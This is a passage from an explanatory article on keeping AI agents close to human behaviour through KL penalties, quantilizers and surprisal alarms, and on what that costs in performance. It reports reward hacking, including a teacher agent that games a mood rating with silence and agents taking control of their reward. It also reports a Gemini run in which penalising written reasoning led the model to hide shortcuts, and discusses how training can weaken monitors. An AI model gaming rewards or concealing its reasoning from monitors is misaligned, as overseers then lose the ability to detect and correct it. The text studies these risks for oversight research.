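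More training data helps only because more of the simple events have already occurred, so the next unprecedented one takes longer to describe. Cohen and colleagues prove that the length of the shortest such description grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity, including the logarithm of the logarithm of elapsed time. They see a similar problem in self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

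The theorem doesn't show that training would find such a policy, or that the policy would be harmful. If the reward captured exactly what people wanted, earning close to the maximum would be fine. Cohen and colleagues argue from earlier research that the reward usually won't capture this, and that a capable agent acting in the real world might earn the most by taking control of its own reward.

They also show that a different measure of distance could be worse. *Total variation distance* is the amount of probability that has to move to turn one policy into another. A limit of one percentage point would let an agent have a 1 percent chance of taking an action that no person ever takes, even if the human model were perfect. KL divergence would be infinite in that case, so a limit on it would rule the action out.

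### A teacher that says nothing

Cohen and colleagues tested part of this argument with Mixtral, an openly available language model that was nearly state of the art at the time. The agent played a teacher in a written conversation, and an unmodified copy of Mixtral played the student. Another program rated the mood of each student reply from 0 to 1, and that rating was the agent's reward. Mixtral was also the human model. The researchers built the agent so that its total KL divergence from the human model over a conversation of 256 tokens could not exceed a budget of either 10 or 20 nats.

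With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, which the rating program scored as a neutral 0.5. Blank turns use few tokens, so the agent could collect many of these rewards in one conversation, and it switched from double to single spacing to fit in even more. It used a large part of its budget in the first few turns. After that, Mixtral predicted more silence, so staying silent used very little of the remaining budget. With 10 nats, the agent could not reliably keep the student silent, but it still used nearly its whole budget to move the conversation toward silence.

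GPT-3.5 compared pairs of conversations. The table shows how often each teacher won, with margins of error between 2 and 5 percentage points.

| Teachers compared | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10-nat agent vs. Mixtral | 15% vs. 85% | 29% vs. 71% |
| 20-nat agent vs. Mixtral | 11% vs. 89% | 4% vs. 96% |
| 20-nat agent vs. 10-nat agent | 18% vs. 82% | 14% vs. 86% |

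An agent that always did something Mixtral does in only 1 conversation in 22,000 would diverge from Mixtral by 10 nats. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even 1 in 22,000 conversations collected for training has a teacher who keeps answering a student with silence. If they are right, the agent was further from people than from Mixtral. But they did not check Mixtral's training data, and text from the web may well include templates and damaged transcripts full of blank lines.

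They also doubled the length of the conversations without increasing the budget, which halved the average divergence per token. Blank turns were about as common as before with a budget of 10 nats and more common with a budget of 20. They therefore advise developers to think about the total divergence instead of the average per token.

The same advice applies to the alarm. If the human model takes the whole conversation into account, surprisal is high when the silence begins and low afterward, because the agent's odd behavior is now part of the history. In the earlier example of the exported customer list, more history helped the alarm spot an unusual step, but here it makes a strange pattern look normal. A running total of surprisal would at least retain the high values from the first few turns of silence.

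In a LessWrong discussion of *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, one reader suggested checking whether behavior looks normal at several scales, such as token by token and in a summary, but noted that the idea would need testing. This check seems promising for the silent teacher. The overseer would find "the teacher never answers" odd even without an alarm, and would understand at once that something was wrong.

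The experiment is small, with six usable training runs on one invented task. Cohen and colleagues dropped a seventh run because the agent had not learned to earn much reward. They acknowledge that the results don't test the claim that near-optimal policies are simple to describe. Silence is simple, but it would be just as simple if it earned no reward. The experiment does support the claim that an agent can move a human model into a simple, inhuman pattern with only a small total divergence from that model.

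### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the ordinary human model with a *pessimistic* one. It ranks candidate models of human behavior by their probability given the records, and keeps each candidate whose probability is at least a fixed fraction of the combined probability of itself and all those ranked above it. It then assigns each action the lowest probability that any remaining candidate gives it.

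Suppose two candidates remain. One predicts that people approve a certain form 90 percent of the time and reject it 10 percent, and the other predicts 60 and 40 percent. The pessimistic model approves the form 60 percent of the time, rejects it 10 percent, and asks a person for help the remaining 30 percent.

If the correct description of human behavior is among the remaining candidates, the pessimistic model never gives an action a higher probability than people do. Lowering the model's probabilities can only increase the agent's divergence from it, so an agent within 10 nats of the pessimistic model is also within 10 nats of the people. In the backup example, the correct candidate gives deletion a probability of zero, so the pessimistic model does too, and an agent with a finite divergence from it would never delete the backups.

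The guarantee holds with high probability if the fixed fraction is small enough. For 99 percent confidence, the fraction must be below 1 percent of the correct candidate's starting weight. If that weight was one in a million, the fraction must be below one in 100 million, so the model keeps some very improbable candidates and requests help more often.

Requests become rarer over time because the sum of the cubes of their probabilities is finite. For example, the probability could fall as one over the square root of the number of actions. The agent would then make about 200 requests in the first 10,000 actions, and the probability would be 1 percent by the end.

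An overseer could apply this idea to the alarm by scoring each action with an ensemble of models of human behavior and using the lowest probability. Approving the loan on the routine-looking form would then raise a flag if even one model treated loans differently. The overseer would also get more false alarms, and the models could still share a mistake. Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to recommend a set of models where mistakes could be catastrophic, unless a strong argument shows that the set covers every relevant possibility.

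The pessimistic model that Cohen and colleagues analyze is too demanding to compute, and they knew of no good approximation. The version of their paper published in 2025 still describes the model as a theoretical alternative, and no practical implementation appears to have followed.

*Golden Handcuffs Make Safer AI Agents* proposes a different agent, which treats a very large loss as possible even though real rewards never fall below zero. Once it has consistently earned high rewards, it avoids new schemes that might plausibly lead to that loss. If its predicted reward falls below a threshold, a trusted mentor takes over. The paper proves that the agent will not cause any event that is simple to describe unless a mentor has caused such an event before. The result addresses the unprecedented simple events in Cohen and colleagues' theorem, but it, too, applies to an idealized agent.

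### How much distance can a faulty reward justify?

Researchers have also measured what happens when ordinary language models move away from their starting point. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large reward model in place of human judges, so that they could measure the "true" reward cheaply. They trained smaller reward models on its judgments and then optimized language models to score well on the smaller ones. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and A and B as constants fitted to the data, the true reward followed

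true reward = d (A − B ln d)

The true reward rises at first and then falls, although the score from the smaller reward model may keep rising. According to the formula, the true reward returns to its starting level when the KL divergence is about 7.4 times its value at the peak. Gao and colleagues also tried a simpler method, in which the language model writes n answers and the reward model picks the best. The formula for that method is d (A − B d), and the gain disappears when the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak of the true reward.

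At any given KL divergence, the true reward was about the same with or without a KL penalty, so adding the penalty was like stopping training earlier. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings, and that a very small, well-targeted change could alter behavior substantially while keeping KL divergence low, as the silent teacher later did.

The rise and fall also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the same formula to results from methods that train a language model directly on human preferences, using GPT-4's judgments to measure quality.

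Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the safe distance depends on the amount of preference data. In their theory, the largest possible gain in true reward is

σ √(2 × the smaller of K and ln(1 + 2pM))

where K is the KL budget, M is the number of comparisons between answers, p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given question, and σ is how much the true reward varies between answers. Once K exceeds the logarithm, a larger budget can't raise this limit and only gives the agent more room to exploit errors. With 300,000 comparisons, the largest number they tested, and a p of 1, that happens at 13.3 nats. Ten times as much data adds only 2.3 nats. In their experiments, a simplified version of the formula accounted for 97 to 99 percent of the variation in performance.

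Aouad and colleagues, like Cohen and colleagues, find that the safe budget grows very slowly with the amount of data, but for a different reason. Aouad and colleagues' limit arises because the comparisons provide little information about the reward, while Cohen and colleagues' theorem concerns the uncertainty that remains about new situations given human records.

Some errors in the reward can make even a tiny divergence unsafe. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) call errors *light-tailed* if the probability of large errors falls at least exponentially fast as their size grows, and *heavy-tailed* if it falls more slowly. They prove that if heavy-tailed errors dominate the reward, a policy can earn an arbitrarily high average reward with almost no KL divergence and no improvement in what people care about.

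Suppose that under the human model, the chance of a mistaken reward above any large number t is 1/t³. An agent that seeks out a reward above 1,000 in one case per 1,000 raises its average reward by about 1, and its distance from the human model is 0.013 nats. If it instead seeks out a reward above a million in one case per 10,000, it raises the average by about 100, and the distance falls to 0.003 nats.

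An alarm on single actions would catch the extreme actions that this average hides, if the human model's small probabilities are accurate. These actions have surprisals of about 21 and 41 nats, far above any reasonable threshold. Kwa and colleagues note that measuring KL divergence on states instead of actions does not solve the problem. The χ² divergence would heavily penalize both policies in this example, but it would not do so for every heavy-tailed distribution.

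It is unclear how often reward errors are heavy-tailed in practice. Kwa and colleagues found that scores from two public reward models mostly looked light-tailed. They also searched for text that would earn an extreme score. The best they found was so improbable that producing it 1 percent of the time would add about 13 nats of KL divergence, while raising the average reward by less than 0.03.

Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the errors are light-tailed and unrelated to the true reward, weakening the KL penalty keeps increasing the true reward. Gao and colleagues nevertheless saw the true reward fall. Kwa and colleagues think this is probably because the errors and the true reward are related in practice, so that the answers a reward model overrates the most also tend to be bad. Future rewards may be riskier than the ones they tested, since some, such as a trading agent's profits, are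 naturally heavy-tailed.

### When the closest imitation is failure

Staying close to human behavior can cause trouble even when the reward is correct. Arbital's *Against mimicry*, an essay from AI researcher Paul Christiano's blog, describes a person teaching a robot to stack blocks. The person stacks them in about three seconds 95 percent of the time and knocks them over the other 5 percent. The robot needs ten seconds to stack them but can knock them over just as a person does. If people never take that long to stack the blocks, the robot imitates the person most closely by knocking them over every time.

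Suppose people do stack slowly, but only once in 10,000 attempts. The agent-first divergence is then 3.0 nats for always failing and 9.2 nats for always succeeding slowly. An anchored agent that earns 1 for success and nothing for failure will succeed more often than it fails only if lambda is below 0.16. The alarm has the same bias toward failure, since a failure has a surprisal of only 3.0 nats, while a slow success has the same surprisal as move 37, even though any overseer can see what the robot is doing and why.

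The essay suggests rewarding the robot for the outcome, or for how well a human rater thinks it carried out the intended behavior. Both bring back the problem of errors in the reward, but unlike an alarm based only on human records, they allow for differences between what people and machines can do.

### Training against the alarm

Suppose an agent takes 100 inscrutable actions a month and the alarm flags 80 of them. The developers then train the agent to avoid high surprisal, and 72 of the 80 disappear.

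If the agent has replaced all 72 with actions that overseers understand, 28 inscrutable actions are left and the alarm flags 8 of them, or 29 percent. The agent is easier to oversee, but the alarm misses most of the remaining inscrutable actions. If half of the replacements are instead more common among people but just as hard to understand in context as the originals, 64 inscrutable actions are left and the alarm flags 8 of them, or 12.5 percent. In both cases the overseer sees useful flags fall from 80 to 8, and can't tell from the alarm how much the agent has improved.

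Something like the second case has happened with another warning signal, the reasoning that language models write before they answer. Overseers can read this reasoning for signs of cheating. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally let a penalty for taking shortcuts apply to a model's written reasoning.

Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes details of a small training run from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run did not contribute to any released model. During training, terms related to shortcuts became 61 percent less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features that suggest shortcuts became 26 percent more frequent in its solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. If the total number of shortcuts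 also rose by 26 percent, the number of unmentioned shortcuts roughly quadrupled.

In a similar run where the penalty could not depend on the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning. This is fairly good evidence that the penalty caused the change, though it comes from one pair of small runs. Google cites the accident as an example of why it does not penalize what its models write in their reasoning.

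The parallel with the alarm is imperfect because a model can stop mentioning a shortcut and still take it, while an agent can't lower the surprisal of its actions without changing what it does. Some of those changes will be improvements, like the anchored driving agents' lower collision rate. But a penalty on surprisal rewards ordinary actions, whether or not they make the agent easier to understand.

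This is a good reason to keep the alarm's score out of training. Developers who want the benefits of anchoring could use one human model as the anchor and reserve another, trained on different records, for the alarm. The two would be only partly separate, because models of the same kind of human behavior will share many errors. The separation would also weaken if developers retrained the agent on its flagged actions, or repeatedly chose the version that raised the fewest flags.

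Keeping the score out of training may not be enough to preserve a warning signal. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) finds that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase a model's control over its written reasoning, and predicts that this reasoning will become harder to monitor as models grow more capable. Nobody appears to have measured whether ordinary training has a similar effect on surprisal.

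Overseers could check by reviewing a random sample of unflagged actions before and after each round of training. This takes a lot of work when inscrutable actions are rare. If 1 unflagged action in 1,000 is inscrutable, a reviewer has to read about 3,000 of them for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. At 15 minutes each, reading them would take 750 hours.

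## What does staying close to human behavior cost in performance?

An anchored agent gives up some reward to stay close to the human model. The reward it can lose on a single decision has a simple limit.

Let V\* be the value of the best action and p the human model's probability for it. An agent that always took this action would have a KL divergence of ln(1/p), so its value minus its penalty would be V\* − λ ln(1/p). The anchored agent chooses the policy that makes this difference as large as possible, and a KL divergence is never negative. Therefore

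average value − λ × KL divergence ≥ V\* − λ ln(1/p)

average value ≥ V\* − λ ln(1/p)

The agent's average value is at most λ ln(1/p) below the value of the best action. If p is 1 in 10,000 and λ is 0.01, the loss is at most 0.092 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 9.2 percentage points if value means the chance of winning. This limit grows slowly as the best action becomes rarer, reaching 13.8 points for a 1-in-a-million action.

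The actual loss is often well below the limit, as in the earlier four-move position, where the odd move wins 70 percent of the time and the most popular move wins 50 percent.

| λ | Largest possible loss | Actual loss in the four-move position |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 92 points | 21 points |
| 0.03 | 28 points | 19 points |
| 0.02 | 18 points | 5 points |
| 0.01 | 9 points | Almost nothing |

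The argument assumes that the agent knows the value of every action. An agent that has never tried the odd move, or has badly underrated it, can lose more.

### Forty decisions

Losses can add up over a long task. Suppose a game lasts 40 moves, and the agent is penalized on each move but rewarded only for the final result. Ignoring the opponent, the same argument applies to the whole plan, with p as the probability that a person would make all 40 moves. If 60 percent of people would make each of the best moves, p is about 1 in 750 million, and the agent could lose up to 20 points at a λ of 0.01. If three of the 40 are instead moves that only 1 in 10,000 people would make, the agent could lose up to 47 points.

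Staying close to human behavior most hinders plans that need several unusual moves in a row. Two moves that the human model gives a probability of 1 in 100 each carry the same total penalty as one move at 1 in 10,000. The first of the two may also be worthless without the second, so an agent that expects to act like a person afterward will undervalue it and may never discover the plan.

An imitation policy's mistakes also compound. Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024), in *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, trained a policy that predicted 97 to 99 percent of the recorded drivers' actions. But when it controlled all the cars in a simulated scene, they reached their destinations only 50 percent of the time, and 14 percent of them collided. Each small error put a car in a situation slightly different from those in the recordings, which made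 the policy's next prediction less reliable.

### Go without human games

Go is the best-known case where human data limited an agent's performance. In 2017, DeepMind introduced AlphaGo Zero, which learned entirely from self-play. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* reports that a similar network trained on human games was better at predicting professionals' moves, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within a day of training. AlphaGo Zero later won 100 games out of 100 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol.

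AlphaGo Zero's 100 wins make human data look more harmful than it is, because the program also had a better network design. The comparison with the human-trained network is fairer, but it is between pure imitation and training without human data. An anchored agent falls somewhere between the two, and Jacob and colleagues found that even a short search makes a human model of Go much stronger.

Go is also a game in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Cornelisse and colleagues point out that in such games, self-play rewarded only for winning is enough to produce strong play against any opponent. A good Go move works even if the opponent doesn't understand it, but a maneuver that other drivers don't expect can cause a crash, so human habits matter more on the road.

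### Driving with an anchor

Cornelisse and Vinitsky trained simulated drivers by self-play, with and without a penalty for departing from a policy that imitates human drivers. In the 200 training scenes, with the same driver controlling every car, both groups reached their destinations 93.4 percent of the time. The drivers trained with the penalty collided less often (3.0 percent against 4.0), and their average distance from the recorded human positions was 0.54 instead of 1.32.

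The penalty helped much more when the other cars repeated recorded human driving. The table gives the results for 10,000 scenes that the drivers had not trained on.

| Other cars | Driver | Reached destination | Collided | Left the road |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same driver | Unanchored | 85.7% | 8.9% | 5.9% |
| Same driver | Anchored | 86.7% | 6.4% | 6.7% |
| Recorded people | Unanchored | 67.4% | 27.3% | 7.0% |
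| Recorded people | Anchored | 76.3% | 14.7% | 9.3% |

The anchor hurt performance on the measure in the last column. The recordings were imperfect, and a car that replayed the recorded actions left the road more than 12 percent of the time. The anchored drivers ignored most of these errors but copied some, and they left the road more often as the penalty grew.

In the successor study by Cornelisse and colleagues, the effect on performance depended on the quality of the anchor. Without any human data, their driver finished 96.7 percent of scenes among recorded traffic without colliding or leaving the road. An anchor trained on 10 minutes of human driving lowered this to 94.1 percent. With 30 minutes it was 96.8 percent, and with 30 hours, 97.6 percent. In the 200 hardest scenes, the anchored drivers still caused collisions 2.1 to 2.8 percent of the time.

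These scores don't count travel time, and the anchored drivers took about 70 percent longer to arrive. Taking longer is part of driving like a person, but it would cost a delivery company money. Anchoring appears to reduce performance less when the measure rewards only safe arrival than when it also rewards speed.

Both studies used the human-first direction of KL divergence, which limits losses differently. An agent could copy people 1 percent of the time and take the best action otherwise. Its divergence would be at most ln(100), or 4.6 nats, so at a λ of 0.01 the penalty would be at most 0.046. The agent could lose another 0.01 by copying people, for a total of 0.056, no matter how rarely people take the best action. A human-first penalty therefore reduces performance only slightly, partly because it does little to stop odd actions.

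### Quantilizers

A *quantilizer* strictly limits how much more often an agent can take any action than people do. Jessica Taylor proposed it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies AI safety. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) illustrates the worry behind it with an agent told to win money on the stock market, whose goal gives no weight to whether it crashes the market along the way.

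A quantilizer ranks the possible actions by estimated value. Starting from the top, it keeps actions until their combined probability under the human model reaches a fraction q, then picks one at random in proportion to those probabilities. If q is 0.01, it picks from the 1 percent of modeled human behavior with the highest estimated value.

A quantilizer makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as the human model does. Its average harm is therefore at most 1/q times the human model's, even if nobody has thought to measure that harm. If the human model would crash the market once in a million decisions, a quantilizer with a q of 0.01 would do so at most once in 10,000. A penalty on KL divergence can't guarantee this limit, because a high enough estimated reward can outweigh the penalty.

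A larger q gives a stronger guarantee but keeps more mediocre actions. In the four-move position, the agent needs a very small q to benefit from the odd move.

| q | Plays the odd move | Average chance of winning | Harm, compared with the human model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (pure imitation) | 0.01% | 48.9% | The same |
| 0.1 | 0.1% | 50.0% | At most 10 times |
| 0.01 | 1% | 50.2% | At most 100 times |
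| 0.001 | 10% | 52.0% | At most 1,000 times |
| 0.0001 | 100% | 70.0% | At most 10,000 times |

The guarantee also weakens quickly if the agent applies the rule separately to each step. If q is one half, the limit on harm grows about a trillionfold over 40 steps. Applying the rule once to whole plans avoids this, but the agent then has to rank those plans and estimate how likely people are to follow them.

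*Rényi divergence as a secondary objective* gives an example in which staying close to human behavior severely reduces performance. An AI can solve Sudoku puzzles, but only by methods people don't use, so when it imitates a person filling in the grid, it almost never gets the right answer. If the imitation succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, a quantilizer with a q of 0.01 solves at most 1 percent of the puzzles. According to the essay, milder measures of distance would let the AI solve the puzzles but give little assurance that it solved them as a person would.

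### The vanishing penalty in reasoning models

Many developers train language models to reason at length about problems with checkable answers, so they have a practical reason to ask how much the KL penalty hurts performance. *DAPO* (2025), a widely used training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, dropped the penalty, arguing that it was unnecessary because a model learning to reason at length moves far from its starting point anyway. It also used a fixed rule instead of a reward model to reward correct answers, which leaves fewer errors for the model to exploit.

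The DAPO recipe raised a model's score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics contest, from 30 to 50 percent, but the paper attributes the gain to other changes and does not test removing the penalty by itself. *UloRL* (2025), a recipe for training on very long answers, followed DAPO in leaving out the penalty.

Other developers kept a small penalty. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports a weight of 0.001, and the developers replaced the anchor with the latest version of the model every 400 training steps. At NVIDIA, Liu, Diao and colleagues used a weight of 0.0001 in *Scaling Up RL* (2025). They argue that dropping the penalty makes most sense for a model with no earlier training in reasoning, whereas theirs could already reason coherently. In their tests, the penalty helped keep the model's answers varied, but it came to dominate training as the model moved away from its anchor, so they too replaced the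 anchor periodically.

Replacing the anchor after each round of training weakens the penalty, even if its weight λ stays the same. Each round multiplies an answer's probability by exp(V/λ), up to rescaling, and the next round uses the result as its anchor. After ten rounds, the best policy is the same as if the original anchor had been kept and λ had been a tenth as large. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) derives this result but finds that using a smaller weight doesn't work as well in practice, so replacing the anchor must also help in some other way.

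The best penalty strength seems to depend on the task. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that a weak penalty, or none, can give better results in mathematics, while other domains benefit from different strengths.

In theory, a weak penalty should barely reduce accuracy when answers are simply right or wrong. Suppose the anchor solves a problem 10 percent of the time, and the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The best policy solves it 23 percent of the time when the penalty's weight, λ, is 1, and 99.96 percent of the time when λ is 0.1. Every right answer becomes more likely by the same factor, so a solution 1,000 times rarer than another stays 1,000 times rarer. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that as λ shrinks, the best policy approaches the anchor with its wrong answers filtered out. Of all the policies that are always right, this one is closest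 to the anchor.

Real training is less tidy. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ARMOR*, trained a mathematics model until its score on new problems peaked, then continued with the peak version as the anchor. Without a penalty, the score on new problems fell even as the training reward rose. Weights of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 only delayed the fall. A weight of 1 prevented it, but the model stopped improving. (These weights aren't directly comparable with λ in the example above, because the training software rescales rewards and averages the penalty over tokens.)

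Huang and colleagues blame the direction of the penalty. If the anchor divides its answers evenly among ten correct methods and the model keeps only one, the agent-first divergence is just 2.3 nats, even though the model has lost nine methods it may need for new problems. The human-first divergence would be infinite. They got better results by dropping the penalty and adding a correct answer from the anchor to every group of training answers, so the model continued to train on methods it might otherwise lose.

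Two other studies found that penalties help stabilize training. In *PrAg-PO* (2026), a penalty weight of 0.04 delayed the collapse of training but gave much lower accuracy than the paper's own method, which varies the prompts. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) rewarded models for being confident in their answers instead of for being correct. A penalty weight of 0.005 moderately reduced collapse in a small model.

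This research is weak evidence of how much performance a model loses by staying close to human behavior, because it anchors the model to an earlier version of itself. Liu and colleagues started from a model that had learned to reason from another AI's answers, and Huang and colleagues used a checkpoint that had already been through reinforcement learning. When they tried anchoring to the original base model, performance deteriorated rapidly. A model can stay close to anchors like these while its reasoning becomes steadily less human.

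### The price of readable solutions

Overseers may care more about being able to check an agent's work than about whether it acts like a person. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI measured how much performance a model loses when its work must be checkable. They first trained a language model on grade-school math problems with a reward only for correct answers. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions became longer and eventually almost unintelligible. Contractors with 45 seconds per solution judged these less accurately and more slowly than solutions from the model before this training.

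The training included a small KL penalty for moving away from the starting model, which had learned from human-written mathematics, but this evidently did not keep the solutions understandable. A stronger penalty might have, but Kirchner and colleagues did not test one.

They then trained a much smaller model to tell right solutions from wrong ones. The large model learned to write both correct solutions that convinced the small model and incorrect ones that fooled it. After several rounds, the contractors could check the correct solutions about as well as those from the starting model. Accuracy was higher than the starting model's but lower than with training for correctness alone. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put accuracy at 60 percent with this method and 80 percent with training for correctness alone.

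Kirchner and colleagues suspected that they had overstated the loss in performance, because their model had to find the answer and justify it in the same text. They suggested using one model to solve the problem and another to rewrite the solution. Kim and Lee tried this with smaller models, and accuracy was 57.0 percent before rewriting and 56.9 percent after. Their version of the original method got only 22.3 percent of problems right, perhaps partly because the model had no room to work out the problem before writing the solution. Kim and Lee did not test whether people could check the rewritten solutions, so their result shows that rewriting can preserve accuracy but not that it helps an overseer.

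Developers of reasoning models face a milder version of the same choice. DeepSeek-R1 tended to mix languages in its reasoning, so its developers added a reward for keeping to one. This made the reasoning easier to read but slightly reduced performance.

A separate rewriting model suits an alarm well because it doesn't change what the agent does and only has to run on flagged actions. But a solution that an overseer can check may not show how the agent reached its answer. Training the rewriting model also requires problems with known answers, which are much easier to find in school mathematics than in running a company's servers.

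### Proofs that nobody foresaw

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that for many optimization problems, even slightly beating the standard approximations is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. In *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026), Scott Aaronson reports that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction.

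Nobody appears to have scored the proof with a model of human mathematicians, but anchoring might suppress new constructions. Suppose a proof needs five steps, each of which mathematicians would take once in 10,000 attempts. The whole sequence then has a probability of 1 in 10²⁰. If the reward is 1 for a proof and 0 for failure, the agent will prefer the proof to a human-like failure only if λ is below about 0.022.

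Finding the proof would be a bigger problem than the penalty. An agent that starts as a copy of the human model and learns only from complete proofs would need about 10²⁰ attempts to find the first one, however small λ is. It would need another incentive to explore those steps, such as rewards for partial progress.

Anchoring could also stop an agent from trying something that takes only familiar steps. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* covers an AI result from May 2026 that disproved a conjecture in geometry. The result used existing tools that apparently hadn't been applied to this problem before. The Harvard mathematician Melanie Matchett Wood said that belief in the conjecture had probably limited human progress. An agent that chose its goals as mathematicians do would rarely have looked for a counterexample.

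In mathematics, people can safely accept results they did not foresee. The Unique Games proof has a version written for the proof checker Lean, so an overseer can confirm that every step is valid without understanding why anyone would take it. The overseer still has to check that the formal statement matches the conjecture. An alarm that paused the work at each unusual step would have slowed it without making the result more certain.

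But checking a proof doesn't explain it. Quanta Magazine describes another mathematical object found by AI, one that an influential 1996 paper had said could not exist. A formal proof has made mathematicians confident in the result, but one of them, Abouzaid, said the effort to digest the original argument had "just begun". People can use a theorem that has been checked while they work on understanding it, but few decisions in driving or business can be checked in a comparable way.

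### A limit, a penalty or an alarm

The four-move position lets us compare the losses in performance directly. Suppose the agent estimates that the odd move wins 70 percent of the time. The table shows the average chance of winning if the agent is right, and if the move is a blunder that wins only 5 percent of the time. The overseer in the last row correctly approves or blocks the move 80 percent of the time. If the overseer blocks it, the agent plays the most popular move.

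| Method | Agent is right | Agent is wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No restriction | 70% | 5% |
| Hard limit that forbids the odd move | 50% | 50% |
| Quantilizer, q of 0.01 | 50% | 50% |
| Penalty, λ of 0.03 | 51% | 45% |
| Penalty, λ of 0.02 | 65% | 16% |
| Penalty, λ of 0.01 | 70% | 5% |
| Alarm | 66% | 41% |

A hard limit gives up all the benefit of a good but odd move, much as robots that stick to the plans people expect often have to act less efficiently. A penalty with a small λ keeps more of the benefit, but it relies on the agent's own estimate, so it can't distinguish a brilliant move from a blunder that the agent has overrated. The alarm does better than a penalty with λ = 0.02 in both columns because the overseer provides a second opinion.

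With these numbers, the alarm gives a higher average chance of winning than the hard limit if the agent is right about more than 36 percent of its odd moves. Above 90 percent, the overseer blocks so many good moves that having no alarm would be better. An overseer who approves only what they understand turns the alarm into a hard limit for inscrutable moves, and might have blocked AlphaGo's move 37.

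The table leaves out the time overseers spend on reviews, which can reach hours a day for a single busy agent. Its figures also hold only if the action can wait. A chess player can spend ten minutes on a flagged move, but it is dangerous for a car to pause in the middle of a lane change.
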